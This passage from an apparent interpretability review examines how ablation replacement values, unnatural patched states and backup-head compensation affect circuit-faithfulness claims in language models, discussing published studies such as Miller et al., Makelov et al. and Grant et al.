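The circuit is identical in all three rows. The outside number carries no information about who should get the drink, but K works only when that number is present.

Replacing activations with zeros can also make a circuit look better than it is. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the circuit, replaced everything else, and counted how often the model's original prediction survived. It survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampling. In the full model, some components lower the logit of the token the model ends up predicting. Zeros remove their effect, so that logit can end up higher than in the full model. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026)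 found something similar in a Llama model. With everything else set to zero, a comparison set of heads kept more of the model's accuracy than the proposed circuit did on several languages, but removing the comparison set did much less damage than removing the circuit.

### Rescoring published circuits

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that anyone testing a circuit has to make: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate whole components or single edges, which replacement values to use, which token positions to change, whether to break a clean run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven earlier works it compares used the same set of choices.

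Miller and colleagues then rescored the name circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads. The remaining heads therefore kept all their connections to one another, including some that aren't in the diagram, such as the direct ones from the previous token heads to the name movers. Miller and colleagues instead ablated every edge missing from the diagram, at the token positions the diagram specifies, which is arguably the fairest test of the original hypothesis. The average score rose to nearly 150%, meaning that the circuit's preference for the right name was about one and a half times as strong as the full model's.

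Smaller changes also affected the circuit's scores. Resampled values gave lower scores than averages, although the difference was statistically clear only for ablations of whole heads. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores. Computing the averages over more prompts raised the scores, probably because an average over a few prompts is still biased towards particular names. The circuit scored higher on sentences that mention the names in one order than in the other.

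The order of averaging and dividing also changed the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Wang and colleagues divide the circuit's average by the model's, which gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 75% and 200%, or 137.5% on average. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real data.

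Scores varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Those extreme scores are less of a concern, because the denominator is close to zero when the full model barely prefers either name. The spread in the middle half is harder to dismiss, and it means that an average near 100% can hide errors in both directions.

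Two replacement values can give different results without either being wrong. Miller and colleagues show this on a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because a compiler produced its weights. At each position, the network outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with zeros destroys this signal, so the edge counts as part of the circuit. Resampling the value from another input leaves the signal intact, so the edge doesn't count. Some other choices in these experiments do have a right answer. For example, if a circuit is described as a set of edges at certain positions, the experiment should test those edges at those positions.

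Conmy and colleagues had used this network to check their search algorithms. They defined the true circuit as the one needed when the replacement values are zeros, but the algorithms searched by resampling or by approximating it, and all three seemed to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit using resampling, made all three algorithms work on edges, and found that each recovered it perfectly. They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task." For the name circuit, researchers should use zeros if they want to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and averages over similar sentences if they want only what chooses between the names.

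If two replacements give different faithfulness scores, they may test different claims, or one of them may disturb the kept components in a way that has nothing to do with the task. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

Several 2026 papers reran their results with other replacement values. Some conclusions held and others did not, so it seems each one has to be checked. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits seemed to work best on the kind of input they came from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model with resampling but in none with averages. With zeros it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits found by resampling for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 with averages in two models, but a circuit for the same task in a third model still scored 0.92. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads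 by how likely they are to be backups, and its ranking hardly changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with zeros, averages, resampled values and random numbers, while a simpler ranking, from ablating heads one at a time, scored between 0.60 and 0.75.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A score that is too high or too low under some replacement could still be useful for choosing between circuits, as long as the better circuit scores higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this condition in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They call the change in what the kept components receive "context distortion". They suspected that some circuits score well because they tolerate the replacement values rather than because they resemble the model.

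They compared pairs of circuits with the same number of parts, since a larger circuit would have an obvious advantage. Each circuit gets two scores. Its faithfulness $F$ is the negative KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's on 100 validation prompts, so higher is better. Its held-out behaviour $Q$ is the share of answers on 100 other prompts in which the circuit agrees with the intact model, mistakes included. (On one task, where the model completes a date range with a later year, they counted any later year as correct.) Faithfulness misranks a pair with better circuit $B$ and worse circuit $W$ if

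$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

The first experiment used random edits instead of a search algorithm to produce circuits. The team started from published circuits for four tasks and swapped parts for others, changing from a single part to three quarters of the circuit. They compared the edited circuits in pairs, using three kinds of replacement to compute $F$. The table gives the share of pairs misranked by faithfulness and the average loss in $Q$, in percentage points, from choosing circuits by faithfulness.

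| Task | Resampling | Average | Zeros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Later year | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On the later-year task, choosing between two circuits by their faithfulness under zeros was slightly less accurate than tossing a coin. But zeros did much better than averages when the team compared the published name circuit with edited versions of it, misranking 3.9% of pairs compared with 33.9%.

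Next they ran four search methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC, and Edge-SP, which learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. They ran each method 30 times per task with different prompts and compared circuits that the same method had found for the same task. With resampling, faithfulness misranked 13.2% of pairs from Edge-SP, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. The pooled rate was 18.0% with resampling, 27.6% with averages and 41.2% with zeros. Replacing KL divergence with the logit difference or a difference in probabilities did not help much.

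The rates for resampling make the problem seem worse than it is, because most of the losses were small. The median loss among these misranked pairs was 0.67 percentage points. Each of the 100 test prompts ran with three different sets of replacement values, so on most of the tasks this is two answers out of 300. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs lost five points or more. EAP-IG had the highest rate, but many of its circuits were about equally good, with an average $Q$ of 99.7% on the later-year task, which made them easy to misrank. Faithfulness and $Q$ also measure slightly different things, so one circuit can match the model's probabilities more closely overall while another agrees with its top answer more often. The results for zeros are harder to discount, because about two thirds of the misranked pairs in the experiment with edited circuits lost at least five points.

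A more basic limitation is that $Q$ itself comes from an intervention. To measure a circuit's held-out behaviour, the team has to replace everything outside it, and they always do so by resampling, so "better" means better under resampling. The misranking rate on the later-year task rises from 4.4% to 53.4% when $F$ switches to zeros while $Q$ stays with resampling. Strictly speaking, this shows that the two replacements disagree. If $Q$ had used zeros, resampling might have had the higher misranking rate.

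Some evidence suggests that $Q$ is the better guide. The team repeated the experiment on ten small networks from InterpBench, a benchmark that supplies the true circuit, and the true circuits all had a $Q$ above 97%. In one of these networks, using zeros as the replacement values gave the true circuit a lower faithfulness score than all 30 circuits that had three quarters of their edges swapped out. That ranking is wrong regardless of $Q$, since the true circuit is known. But on the Python task the published circuit reaches a $Q$ of only 34%, and three of the four search methods found circuits that do better on average. Either the published circuit describes the model poorly or $Q$ is a poor measure of how well it does so. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's outputs without being its mechanism.

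The last experiment tested whether the altered inputs cause the misranking. From the search results, the team selected 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least half a point. They left both circuits unchanged but restored the intact model's values for the same prompt at some of the excluded connections. They did this for random subsets of the receiving components, starting with 80% of the components and working down to 5%, with ten subsets at each level. If restoring the values for a subset made faithfulness rank the better circuit higher on the validation prompts, they tried the same subset on the held-out prompts.

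This reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore the inputs at the 5% level, typically those to a single component. The repairs also worked in 49 of the 50 cases that had used resampling, which takes all its replacement values from real prompts. A value that is normal in its own prompt can still be wrong in another. For example, suppose K outputs "Mary" whenever a signal from inside the circuit is larger than a reference signal from outside it, and both signals grow with the length of the sentence. In a short sentence, the signal is 3 and the reference is 2, so K outputs "Mary". If the reference is replaced with its value from a long sentence, perhaps 7, K outputs "John".

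The 96 cases show that the ranking depends on what the kept components receive, but they are weaker evidence that distortion explains misranking in general. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, most pairs were already close, and the team ran no matched random controls. It would help to know how often the same procedure makes a correct ranking wrong. Restoring intact signals also gives a circuit information it might not compute by itself, which is why Geng and colleagues offer the method as a diagnosis and not as a better score.

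### A signal that never changes

The same problem affects experiments that ablate a few components and leave the rest alone. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten questions about capital cities, each with two options labelled A and B. For each question, Yavuz picked the 12 neurons in two of the model's layers whose removal seemed to most reduce the margin, which is the correct letter's logit minus the other letter's.

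These neurons look important by the usual standards. Setting all 12 to zero at the last token lowers the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers has no effect. The neurons' individual effects add up almost perfectly to the group's effect. The effects also carry over to rephrased questions, and zeroing the group still lowers the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

Then Yavuz gave the same neurons the values they take on other capital questions, and the margin stayed within about 1% of its original value. This held whether or not the other question had the same correct letter. The neurons' activations are nearly constant across these questions. Their median size is 2.53, and on a given question they typically differ by only 0.12 from their average on the others. The outside number in the first example about K behaves the same way.

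Setting a neuron's value to zero shows whether the model's answer depends on the neuron being active. Replacing the value with one from another question shows whether the answer depends on what the neuron does for this question in particular. We need the second result to say that a neuron helps the model recall that Paris is the capital of France, because a neuron that is equally active for France and Sweden cannot distinguish Paris from Stockholm, even if zeroing it makes the model's answers much worse.

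The neurons may still signal that the answer should be a letter, or that the question is about capitals. Every question in the set would share those signals, but swapping in values from an arithmetic question might reveal them. The experiment is also small, with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and interventions at one token position. A second study in the same paper suggests that using values from other questions instead of zeros does not always change the result. Its questions took two steps of reasoning, and values from other questions disrupted the answers about as much as zeros did.

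### Putting the replacement into the claim

Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their ablation precisely and decide which task they expect the circuit to perform. *Circuit Condensation* does this. It uses resampling throughout and warns that its edge counts do not imply that the circuit would work with all other activity set to zero. For the name circuit, the claim would become that, given a sentence that calls for a name, these heads choose which name, as tested by replacing the other heads with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names.

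That is more accurate, but it is also a smaller claim. To draw a conclusion about ordinary runs, in which nothing is replaced, we still need the premise that the replacement is fair. Agreement between the results of several replacements is some evidence for that premise. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) checks for such agreement by repeating its main experiments with averages instead of zeros. If the results disagree, though, we again have to ask whether the replacements test different claims or one of them damages the model's computation.

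One way to choose the replacement value is optimal ablation (Li and Janson, 2024), which learns a constant for each ablated component that keeps the output as close as possible to the full model's. With this method, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found better agreement with the model for some circuits on the Python task, but large gaps remained on the name task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues for a stricter test, in which replacing an irrelevant component's value with any value it takes on ordinary text, not only its average, should not affect the output. In early experiments this test was much harder for the paper's own circuits to pass, so the paper settled for averages. Such a strict test could also reject a correct circuit, because Geng and colleagues' results suggest that values from real prompts can break one.

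### Controls and statistical tests

Controls help most when they match the claim. The usual control is a comparison with random neurons, which shows that a group matters more than an arbitrary one. Yavuz's neurons passed that control easily. For a claim about what the neurons represent, resampling their activations from similar inputs is a better match and takes little compute. Searching thousands of components for the largest effect will also turn up a large one, even if partly by luck. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) therefore swaps the labels within pairs of examples, repeats its entire selection procedure, and checks whether the real result stands out from the results with swapped labels. The paper notes that passing this test does not show that the components are the only ones that would work, or that anyone has interpreted them correctly.

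Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such comparisons into formal tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as the other way round. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's, then $|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}| < 0.1$.
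- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that someone has added to the circuit.

Two circuits compiled by hand into tiny transformers passed all three tests. Among four circuits from trained models, the one for repeating an earlier sequence passed independence and minimality, and the Python circuit passed minimality. The name circuit and the later-year circuit failed all three. Removing about half the edges from the later-year circuit, or about a fifth from the name circuit, changed faithfulness little.

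The team also ran easier tests against random circuits, and the published circuits did well. The name and later-year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This is good evidence that the published circuits capture something real about the model, even if they are not complete or tidy mechanisms.

These tests still depend on the choice of replacement values, because each one starts from scores that vary with that choice. Shi and colleagues mostly used values from a corrupted prompt. With those values, removing the name circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, because replacing everything gives the model's ordinary output for the corrupted prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit leaves a mixture of two prompts. This did not happen with zeros. Separately, a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data fail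 to show a difference, and the team did not measure how often the tests would miss a real one.

The most elaborate proposal is Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. It makes the replacement part of the definition of the score:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X, I) \sim \mathcal{D} \times \Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,]$$

Here $X$ is an input from a stated distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $I$ is an intervention from a stated distribution $\Pi$, and $Y$ is the result of one experiment on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who changes $\Pi$, for instance by switching from resampled values to zeros, estimates a different quantity.

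Asiaee then deals with a common bad habit. Researchers look at their results as they come in and stop when they are satisfied, but an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \ldots$, one after each experiment, such that

$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \ge 1 - \delta$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, there is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value, so a researcher can stop at any point. To build the intervals, the researcher can imagine a gambler who bets against each possible value of $\theta$ as the results arrive, and rule out a value once the gambler has multiplied the stake by 20. The researcher can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, if they reweight the results to match $\Pi$.

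On the name task, this method needed 102 experiments to certify that a 13-head circuit restores at least 90% of the model's behaviour on average, compared with 1,875 for a simpler method. Asiaee also shows how much $\Pi$ matters by comparing a network that reads handwritten digits with a compressed version of it. The two networks agreed 98% of the time when each internal value had a 10% chance of being swapped for its value on another image, but 56% of the time when that chance was 50%.

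The guarantee covers only the estimate, and Asiaee says that it does not settle whether an explanation captures the causal structure of interest. On the name task, restoring only the three name movers, a slice through the circuit, recovers an estimated 96.4% of the behaviour, compared with 97.2% for all 13 heads, and they took only 110 experiments to pass the 90% mark. A researcher could therefore certify a high score for a circuit that leaves out most of the mechanism. The score also counts any restoration above 100% as 100%, which would hide an overshoot like the one Miller and colleagues found.

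## Interventions that create states the model never enters

Even when every value in a patched activation comes from a real prompt, the combination can be one that no prompt produces, such as the short sentence's signal paired with the long sentence's reference. We learn something about the network from its behavior in such a state, but perhaps not how it handles ordinary text. To draw conclusions about ordinary text from that behavior, we need the second premise, that interventions leave the network in realistic states.

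Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how easily patching violates that premise. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a circle of radius $r$. One natural activation lies at the right edge, a distance $r$ from the centre, and another lies at the top. A patch that takes the first coordinate from the one and the second coordinate from the other lands at $(r, r)$, measured from the centre. Its distance from the centre is

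$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

which is 41% further out than any natural activation of that class.

They also prove that, in general, mixing coordinates is certain to stay inside the natural set only if every value one coordinate can take occurs with every combination of values the others can take. A convex set with this property is a box with its sides parallel to the axes. Real activations are unlikely to form such a box, because their coordinates all depend on the same text and tend to vary together. The theorem implies only that some pair of activations will produce an unnatural mixture. It doesn't establish how common or extreme such mixtures are, or whether later layers respond to them.

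Grant and colleagues measured how far three interventions move activations from their natural distribution in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions. The second replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third is a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find directions in activation space that, when patched, give the output a hypothesised algorithm predicts. They compared the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the points of one cloud to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between sets of natural activations. Grant and colleagues note that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

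### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some divergence doesn't change what later layers compute. If the next weight matrix is $W$ and the patch adds an unnatural vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ to the state $h$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, and everything afterwards is the same. For example, a unit that adds two coordinates gives the same result if the patch adds 3 to one and subtracts 3 from the other. A later layer that uses only the sign of a value also gives the same result for 0.5 and 5, even if 5 never normally occurs alongside the rest of the state.

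Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim being tested. Adding 3 to one coordinate and subtracting 3 from another does not affect a claim about their sum, but it would ruin a measurement of how much each coordinate contributes to that sum.

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs, or if it causes a change in behaviour that appears only in other contexts. Their example is a small network that adds three units and classifies an input as A if the total is positive. Each class has two natural activations. To turn a B into an A, the experimenter adds the difference between the classes' average activations.

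| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch turns both Bs into As, as a researcher would have predicted. But the first patched B gets its whole score from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. A researcher who saw only the outputs would count this result as support for the hypothesis, although it is not evidence of how the network recognises a natural A.

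An extended version of the network has a third answer, C, and a signal from the context. While the signal is weak, the patched B gives A, as intended. Once the signal passes 0.75, the patched B gives C instead, although no natural input gives C at that signal level. An experimenter who tested the patch only with a weak signal would miss this change.

One suggested safeguard is to move the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations. In the example this removes the effect, and Grant and colleagues take that as confirmation that the divergence caused it. I think the example shows less, because the nearest mixture is the midpoint between the two natural As, which is itself unnatural and has a total of 0. The move also removes the effect for the second B, which had used only unit 1, a normal route for class A.

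Another approach is to train the intervention to stay close to natural states. Grant and colleagues add a term to the objective that DAS minimises. For each patched activation $\hat h$, they collect natural activations from inputs where the hypothesised variables have the values that the patch should produce, and average them to get a target $h_{CL}$. The added term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL})$$

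which is small when the two vectors are close and point the same way. On a 7-billion-parameter model, giving this term a small weight reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patching experiments in which the network gives the output the hypothesis predicts.

They also tried a modified loss, which compares only the directions that carry the variables, on artificial activations with ten classes. Training on this loss alone gave a distance of 0.007 along those directions, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and both had an accuracy above 99%. The modified loss did better when they trained on one group of classes and tested on another. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on the unfamiliar classes. But the runs used three objectives, so other differences between the objectives may explain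 part of that correlation.

An intervention that keeps activations closer to natural ones is less likely to open a silent pathway, but it still can, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. The target is also an average, and an average of natural activations can be unnatural. In the three-unit network, the average class-A activation is the midpoint, whose total is 0, so the network classifies it as B.

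### The subspace patching illusion

An earlier paper describes a particularly misleading case. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, study patches that change an activation along a single direction and leave the rest alone. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, patching from input A into input B gives

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

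Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 if Mary comes before John in the sentence and −1 if she comes after, but no later component reads it. Later components do read the second coordinate, but it is 0 on every sentence. This part of the network therefore plays no role in choosing a name. Now patch from $(1, 0)$ into $(-1, 0)$ along the diagonal:

1. The diagonal direction is $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$.
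2. The source activation $(1, 0)$ has a component of $1/\sqrt{2}$ along it, and the target $(-1, 0)$ has $-1/\sqrt{2}$.
3. The difference is $\sqrt{2}$, and multiplying it by $v$ gives $(1, 1)$.
4. Adding this to the target gives $(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$.

The second coordinate is now 1, and the output changes. Other patches between the same two activations do nothing:

| Part copied from the source | Patched activation | Value that later components read |
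| --- | --- | --- |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal only | (0, 1) | 1 |

Copying the whole activation has no effect, but copying only its component along the diagonal does, because this converts a difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant. A search method like DAS rewards any direction that changes the output in the right way, so it also rewards combining the two.

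They found such a direction in the layer-8 MLP of GPT-2 small. This MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers that receive their position signal. Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Its output matrix maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in this hidden layer and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A share above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

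| Part patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that they ignore | 0% | 13.9% |

(For the residual stream, "later components" means the queries of the three name movers, since no direction there is invisible to every later component.)

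Removing the ignored part of the residual stream direction reduces its effect only slightly, as expected of a genuine signal. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the ignored part is removed, and patching the entire MLP slightly strengthens the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues also checked the MLP's output along the direction that most affects the name movers' attention. This output barely depends on the order of the names in ordinary runs, but depends on it strongly after the patch.

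The strongest evidence came from an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues used an MLP with random weights. They gave it the same input as the real MLP, trained a new direction in its hidden activations, and patched along that direction. They then added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching the original direction had. A random MLP contains no learned information about names, so the effect must come from its position between two groups of heads that pass a signal from one to the other. That signal is present in the MLP's input, so some hidden direction will vary with it. The output matrix can write almost any vector to the residual stream, so some other hidden direction can reproduce the signal. They therefore expect the illusion in most MLPs that lie between two communicating parts of a circuit.

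They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along one direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared when they patched the whole MLP or removed the ignored part of the direction. They also showed that these patches are closely related to a popular method of editing facts, which makes a small change to an MLP's output matrix. This helps explain an earlier finding by Hase and colleagues that edits can succeed in layers that do not seem to store the fact. An edit that works through a dormant pathway is poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

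### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that captures a real signal will often have an ignored part too. In their view, this part is an ordinary consequence of geometry.

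Wu and colleagues illustrate this with Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which copies its input $x$. Its hidden layer is $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Patching the third unit from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5. Patching along the diagonal of the first two units gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and also an output of 5. Makelov and colleagues regard the third unit as genuine and the diagonal as illusory. But when Wu and colleagues remove the part of the third unit's direction that the output ignores, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ remains. Patching along this gives an output of only 1.8, so the genuine direction keeps 20% of its effect and fails the test.

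The 20% figure arises because the vector $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ is shorter than 1, while the patching formula assumes a length of 1. Rescaling the vector gives a patched layer of $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of 5, so the direction keeps its full effect. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, which is wrong for this network. But the diagonal also passes the rescaled test, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine unit does. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions here, and the broader objection holds despite the error. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the hidden layer makes the diagonal and the third unit swap roles.

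Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from language models is weak. Patching the MLP direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. They add that a patch can remove half of a tiny preference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues reply that several heads share the position signal, so one component can matter without flipping the answer. Wu and colleagues' own experiments support this. When they applied DAS to single heads in layer 8, every head scored 0%, including two of the S-inhibition heads, so judging by flipped answers would imply that those two heads don't carry the signal either.

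Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. DAS learned a new direction for each pair of facts, and that direction never had to work on any other pair, so DAS may have found only a way to return the other prompt's answer. The conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which has Atticus Geiger as an additional author, says the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Overfitting does not explain the result on the name task, where the test sentences used a new template and new names, objects and places.

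Another possible description of the MLP is that both diagonals carry the position of the name and their effects on the second coordinate cancel. In the two-coordinate example, $(-1, 0)$ is the sum of $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ and $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Patching along one diagonal would then disturb this balance and reveal one of two real signals. The arithmetic allows this, but Makelov and colleagues consider it unlikely because near-perfect cancellation would have to be common, and because the random MLP gives the same result.

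On the name task, Makelov and colleagues make the stronger case. The overlap with ignored directions proves little by itself, as Wu and colleagues say, but they do not address the random MLP in their reply, and patching the whole MLP does not move the model towards the wrong name. The two teams also agree on more than the titles suggest. Wu and colleagues conclude that the layer-8 MLP carries hardly any information about name position, and both teams find a good direction in the residual stream. Their remaining disagreement is partly about whether to call a pathway that works only under intervention an illusion or "latent causal structure". For a claim about ordinary runs, the label matters less than the fact that the model does not normally use the pathway.

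Makelov and colleagues recommend patching at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where signals from earlier components cannot bypass the patch. When a direction inside a component appears to matter, patching the whole component is another check that takes little extra work. If patching the direction has a large effect and patching the whole component has none, the effect may be an artifact of the intervention, although signals that cancel within the component would produce the same result.

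### When the intervention changes the route

Besides making an unused pathway look important, as in the illusion, an intervention can make a pathway that the model normally uses look unimportant. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They asked OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to add three-digit numbers in steps, as in "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". Then they changed the second 511 to 611. If the model calculates the next number from the written step, it should continue with 641.

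When a written step was changed, the model gave the number that followed from the change only 39.3% of the time, averaged over five kinds of step. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it gave the original answer about half the time. This could mean that the written steps often don't affect the answer. But the model might also have been relying on the steps until one of them looked wrong, because when Kang and colleagues let it keep writing after a change, it usually pointed out the error and corrected it.

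They tested this on the second addition by controlling the model's attention. They recorded attention patterns on 20 other problems and imposed them on the runs with a changed number:

| Attention pattern | Answers that follow the changed number |
| --- | --- |
| Free to respond to the change | 21.1% |
| Copied from runs with a similar change | 14.7% |
| Copied from unchanged runs | 73.3% |

With the attention pattern of an ordinary run, the model mostly used the number on the page. The second row shows that freezing attention alone does not have this effect. Patches in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the answer that followed from the change, while earlier and later patches mostly left the original answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that early layers detect the inconsistency and later attention shifts away from it, so a patch in the middle layers comes too late for the model to change how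 it gets the answer.

If so, the first experiment measured how the model treats a step that looks wrong, not how it treats the steps it normally writes. But a wrong number combined with the attention pattern of an error-free run is also a state the model never enters, which complicates the evidence. The 73.3% figure shows that the shift in attention explains much of the resistance to the change, but it is less direct evidence that the model relies on the written number when nobody interferes. The effect was also weaker at most other steps, and the task is simple enough that the model may be able to do it without writing anything down.

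### Are all unusual states suspect?

A ban on unnatural states would rule out many of the most informative experiments, because two variables that always agree in ordinary runs can be separated only by a state in which they disagree. In the sorting example, the intervention that used a 7 distinguished quicksort from mergesort by putting both programs in impossible states. Quicksort had a number larger than 4 to the left of the 4, and mergesort had half a list out of order just before the final merge. The intervention that used a 9 left both programs in ordinary states and was uninformative.

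The sorting test is trustworthy because the instructions that handle the misplaced 7 also handle every other list. But in the three-unit network, the result came from a unit that natural inputs never activate. It therefore seems more useful to ask which components produced the effect, and whether they were active in their normal range, than to ask only how unusual the patched state was. This is close to the matching condition that Craver and colleagues proposed for biological experiments. It can still miss problems, because each component can stay within its normal range while their combination is new.

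How realistic the activations in an experiment need to be also depends on its purpose. A researcher testing whether a direction can steer a model does not need the model to use that direction in normal operation. Grant and colleagues note that a researcher may even want to push activations far along a direction that later layers are thought to ignore, to check that those layers do ignore it.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a library that automates some of these checks for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library flags patched activations that lie unusually far from natural ones, adjusting for how much natural activations vary in each direction. It labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. This is a reasonable warning, but a patch that works through the normal mechanism can also have a large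 effect, and the changed 7 would fail the same check.

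## Compensation and cancelling errors

The name movers in GPT-2 small copy "Mary" to the output, yet *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that removing all three main name movers lowered the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of 11%. The eight backup name movers had made up for most of the loss, and their direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Someone who saw only the 11% loss would wrongly conclude that the main name movers hardly matter.

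An intervention can therefore mislead even if the replacement values are fair and the internal state is realistic. The third premise rules out compensation, which can lead researchers to dismiss a component that matters, and cancelling errors, which can lead them to accept a false hypothesis.

### What the backup heads do

A rise in the backups' contribution doesn't prove that they preserve the behaviour. To test this, *Conditional Co-Ablation* removes the name movers and holds the backups at their outputs from the intact model, so they can't respond. The logit difference then falls by a further 0.57. The backups' contribution had risen by 1.11, about twice as much, so something else presumably responds when they can't.

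Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. This is why ablating heads one at a time misses backups: while the name movers work, removing a backup changes little. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore scores each head $u$ by how much its importance grows once a set of heads $S$ is gone:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ present})$$

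Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the output when $u$ is ablated. The score is high for a backup head and about zero for a head that is irrelevant or equally important in both conditions.

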